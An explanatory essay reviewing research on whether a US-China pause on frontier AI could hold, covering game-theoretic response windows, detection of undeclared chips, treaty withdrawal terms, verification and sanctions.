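*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause between two such rivals could last. In its scenario, one state is six months ahead of the other in AI. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development.

If the follower cheats at the very beginning, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, so the leader has that long to respond. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

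Both states keep installing chips during the pause, however, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The later a follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. After 24 months, the response window has shrunk to 5.74 months.

Monitoring deters cheating if the risk of being caught in time makes cheating worth less, on average, than complying. In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time, but only 1 if the rival does, because the race then resumes. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth an average of about 2.5 points, roughly the same as complying.

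As the window gets shorter, the states need more intensive monitoring to keep that 32 per cent chance. Neither will give up more than 1.5 points for this monitoring, because that is all each state gains from a pause rather than a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of monitoring to each state | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
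| **12** | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, after which both states would rather race than bear it. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months would remain for a state that cheated to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never start, because each state would face a cost of 1.72 points from the beginning. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the pause could hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

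### What Gan had to assume

The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan chose how much the governments value survival and control of AI, the costs of development and monitoring, and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fixes the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks as well, the pause might last only until month 12.4.

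Another assumption is that being overtaken is a disaster in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. A government that cared only about who reached that stage first would have less to fear from cheating.

Even when a pause on advanced AI can hold, a race is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

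In the model, the American lead can make the United States less willing to agree to a pause, but it also gives the United States more time to respond if China cheats. An agreement may therefore be harder to keep once the two countries are close. If China were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the United States, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause could start at Gan's original monitoring cost.

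Negotiators could gain time by limiting computing power. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the council cap chip production, and if computing power stopped growing altogether, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Destroying existing chips and the means of making them would add much more time, perhaps a decade or longer, but Scher and colleagues decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI services. Gan suggests that both states also commit to the same safety research and let each other verify it. This would make the pause more valuable to them, and in one calculation it extends the last workable date to month 25.5.

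### Finding what nobody declared

Gan treats monitoring as something states can buy more of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) asks whether it would work at all as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Inspectors would have to check how declared chips are used, track new ones from the factory, and find any undeclared ones. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing power at which a measure stops being effective.

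They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Satellites can usually pick out a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but smaller ones are much harder to tell apart from ordinary commercial buildings. If a government is hiding a facility, inspectors cannot rule out even one with several times the power of 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten count about 20 million AI chips worldwide and think roughly a million might be impossible to trace to an owner.

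These figures are far from the draft's limit of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. A facility too small for satellites to recognise could therefore exceed the 10²⁴ limit in two weeks. One such model would probably not be dangerous, since larger ones already exist, but the same amount of computation would produce a more capable model if secret research improved the training methods.

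The estimate of 10,000 comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Whistleblowers, whom the draft would protect and offer asylum, might also reveal sites that satellites miss. Inspectors don't have to find everything to deter cheating, since a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough in Gan's example.

But at that level of monitoring, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Scher and colleagues think nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. An agreement that only made cheating unprofitable on average would not meet that standard.

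### Leaving openly

A party might leave the agreement instead of cheating. Finke compared eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that their exit terms mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. None set out criteria for ending the treaty once it had.

Finke proposes a five-year limit on training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave earlier on four months' notice.

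The notice period is based on the danger that a state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to train a model at the limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume its own work by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

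The same clause would make it easy for a party to leave for other reasons, since each state would decide for itself what counted as extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under similar wording, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states.

Finke also suggests that, without an exit clause, a state might justify leaving by treating an outsider's progress as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. This is doubtful, because the article requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and states that had negotiated with outsiders in mind could hardly claim that.

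The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining parties could still attack its AI projects. A state that was leaving to race for advanced AI would want to keep its chips, so these terms also depend on the threat of force.

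Finke assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's AI and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That is a weak safeguard if a breach might bring a decisive military advantage. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger one, similar to an exchange of hostages, in which the United States and China would each install switches in the other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. They left it out of the draft. Each government would have to worry that its rival might use the switches without cause.

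### Inspection instead of trust

Many supporters of a pause hope that inspection can replace trust. In a blog post, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo says that with the right tools, both countries could slow down "without having to naively trust one another". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They think it could expand the scope for cooperation, but note that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research and testing.

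According to Gan's summary, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Better technology would not remove this difficulty. Gan's monitoring costs cover only the resources that monitoring uses, not this harm.

At the start of Gan's pause, each state gains 1.5 points and loses 0.86 to monitoring, which leaves 0.64 before counting any harm from opening its sites to a rival. If that harm exceeded 0.64 for either state, the pause could not begin. Even a harm of 0.3 points would move the last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 12.

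The information disclosed under the draft might do harm. Each party would give the technical body a register of where its large chip clusters were, and the technical body would share it with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that chips in declared facilities are easier to disable, so the register would also be a list of targets. Inspectors would review the code and data for each medium-sized training run. They could not take storage devices away, but they might remember what they had read. In Gan's model, knowledge from the leader accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, so an inspection that leaked the leader's methods could shorten the response window it was meant to protect.

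The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. This protects secrets, but a rival would probably be most suspicious of those sites. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warned that concerns about access, security and relative advantage could complicate even the talks between the US and Chinese governments.

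### After the alarm

Detection deters a state only if the state expects a response. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis, and under the draft, the council can act against the United States or China only if the accused country consents. In Gan's model, the injured state responds by restarting its own programme. That response is believable in the main example, because the state gets 1 point if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

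The threat to restart is less believable when the race is more dangerous. Gan also ran the model with the risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join in, just as the injured side in the larger groups in Barrett's model would rather forgive than punish. The leader's threat would therefore deter nobody. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to become believable, and the pause could hold only between month 6.1 and month 10.4.

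Sanctions would avoid the danger of a race, but they may be too slow. Libya handed over the two bombing suspects only after seven years of sanctions, whereas the response window in Gan's example is never longer than a year.

### Reasons for hope

Optimists can reply that AI is unusually well suited to this kind of agreement. Only two states have to agree at first, and each has a strong interest in watching the other. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could together bring in or restrain almost everyone else. They would need to do so, because an agreement between the two alone would probably last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

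A few companies also control the supply of chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and three firms make the specialised memory. Members could therefore withhold chips from a state that stayed out, although it would still benefit from a safer world. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put similar pressure on non-members. This leverage would be weaker against China, which is developing its own chips. Taiwan's cooperation would need a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

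The two countries also share the danger. Tsinghua CISS, an international security research centre in Beijing, sees signs that they are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. If both governments came to believe that a secret project would endanger the country running it as much as its rival, they would be in an assurance game. Inspection would then serve mainly to reassure them, and it would matter less that the threat to restart a dangerous race was hard to believe.

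Scher and colleagues think governments can start without sharing that belief. They describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations and research on verification, then moves to secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and confidential reports on the most important systems. The incident channel belongs to this early part of the path. The two governments would test inspections and negotiate binding limits only later.
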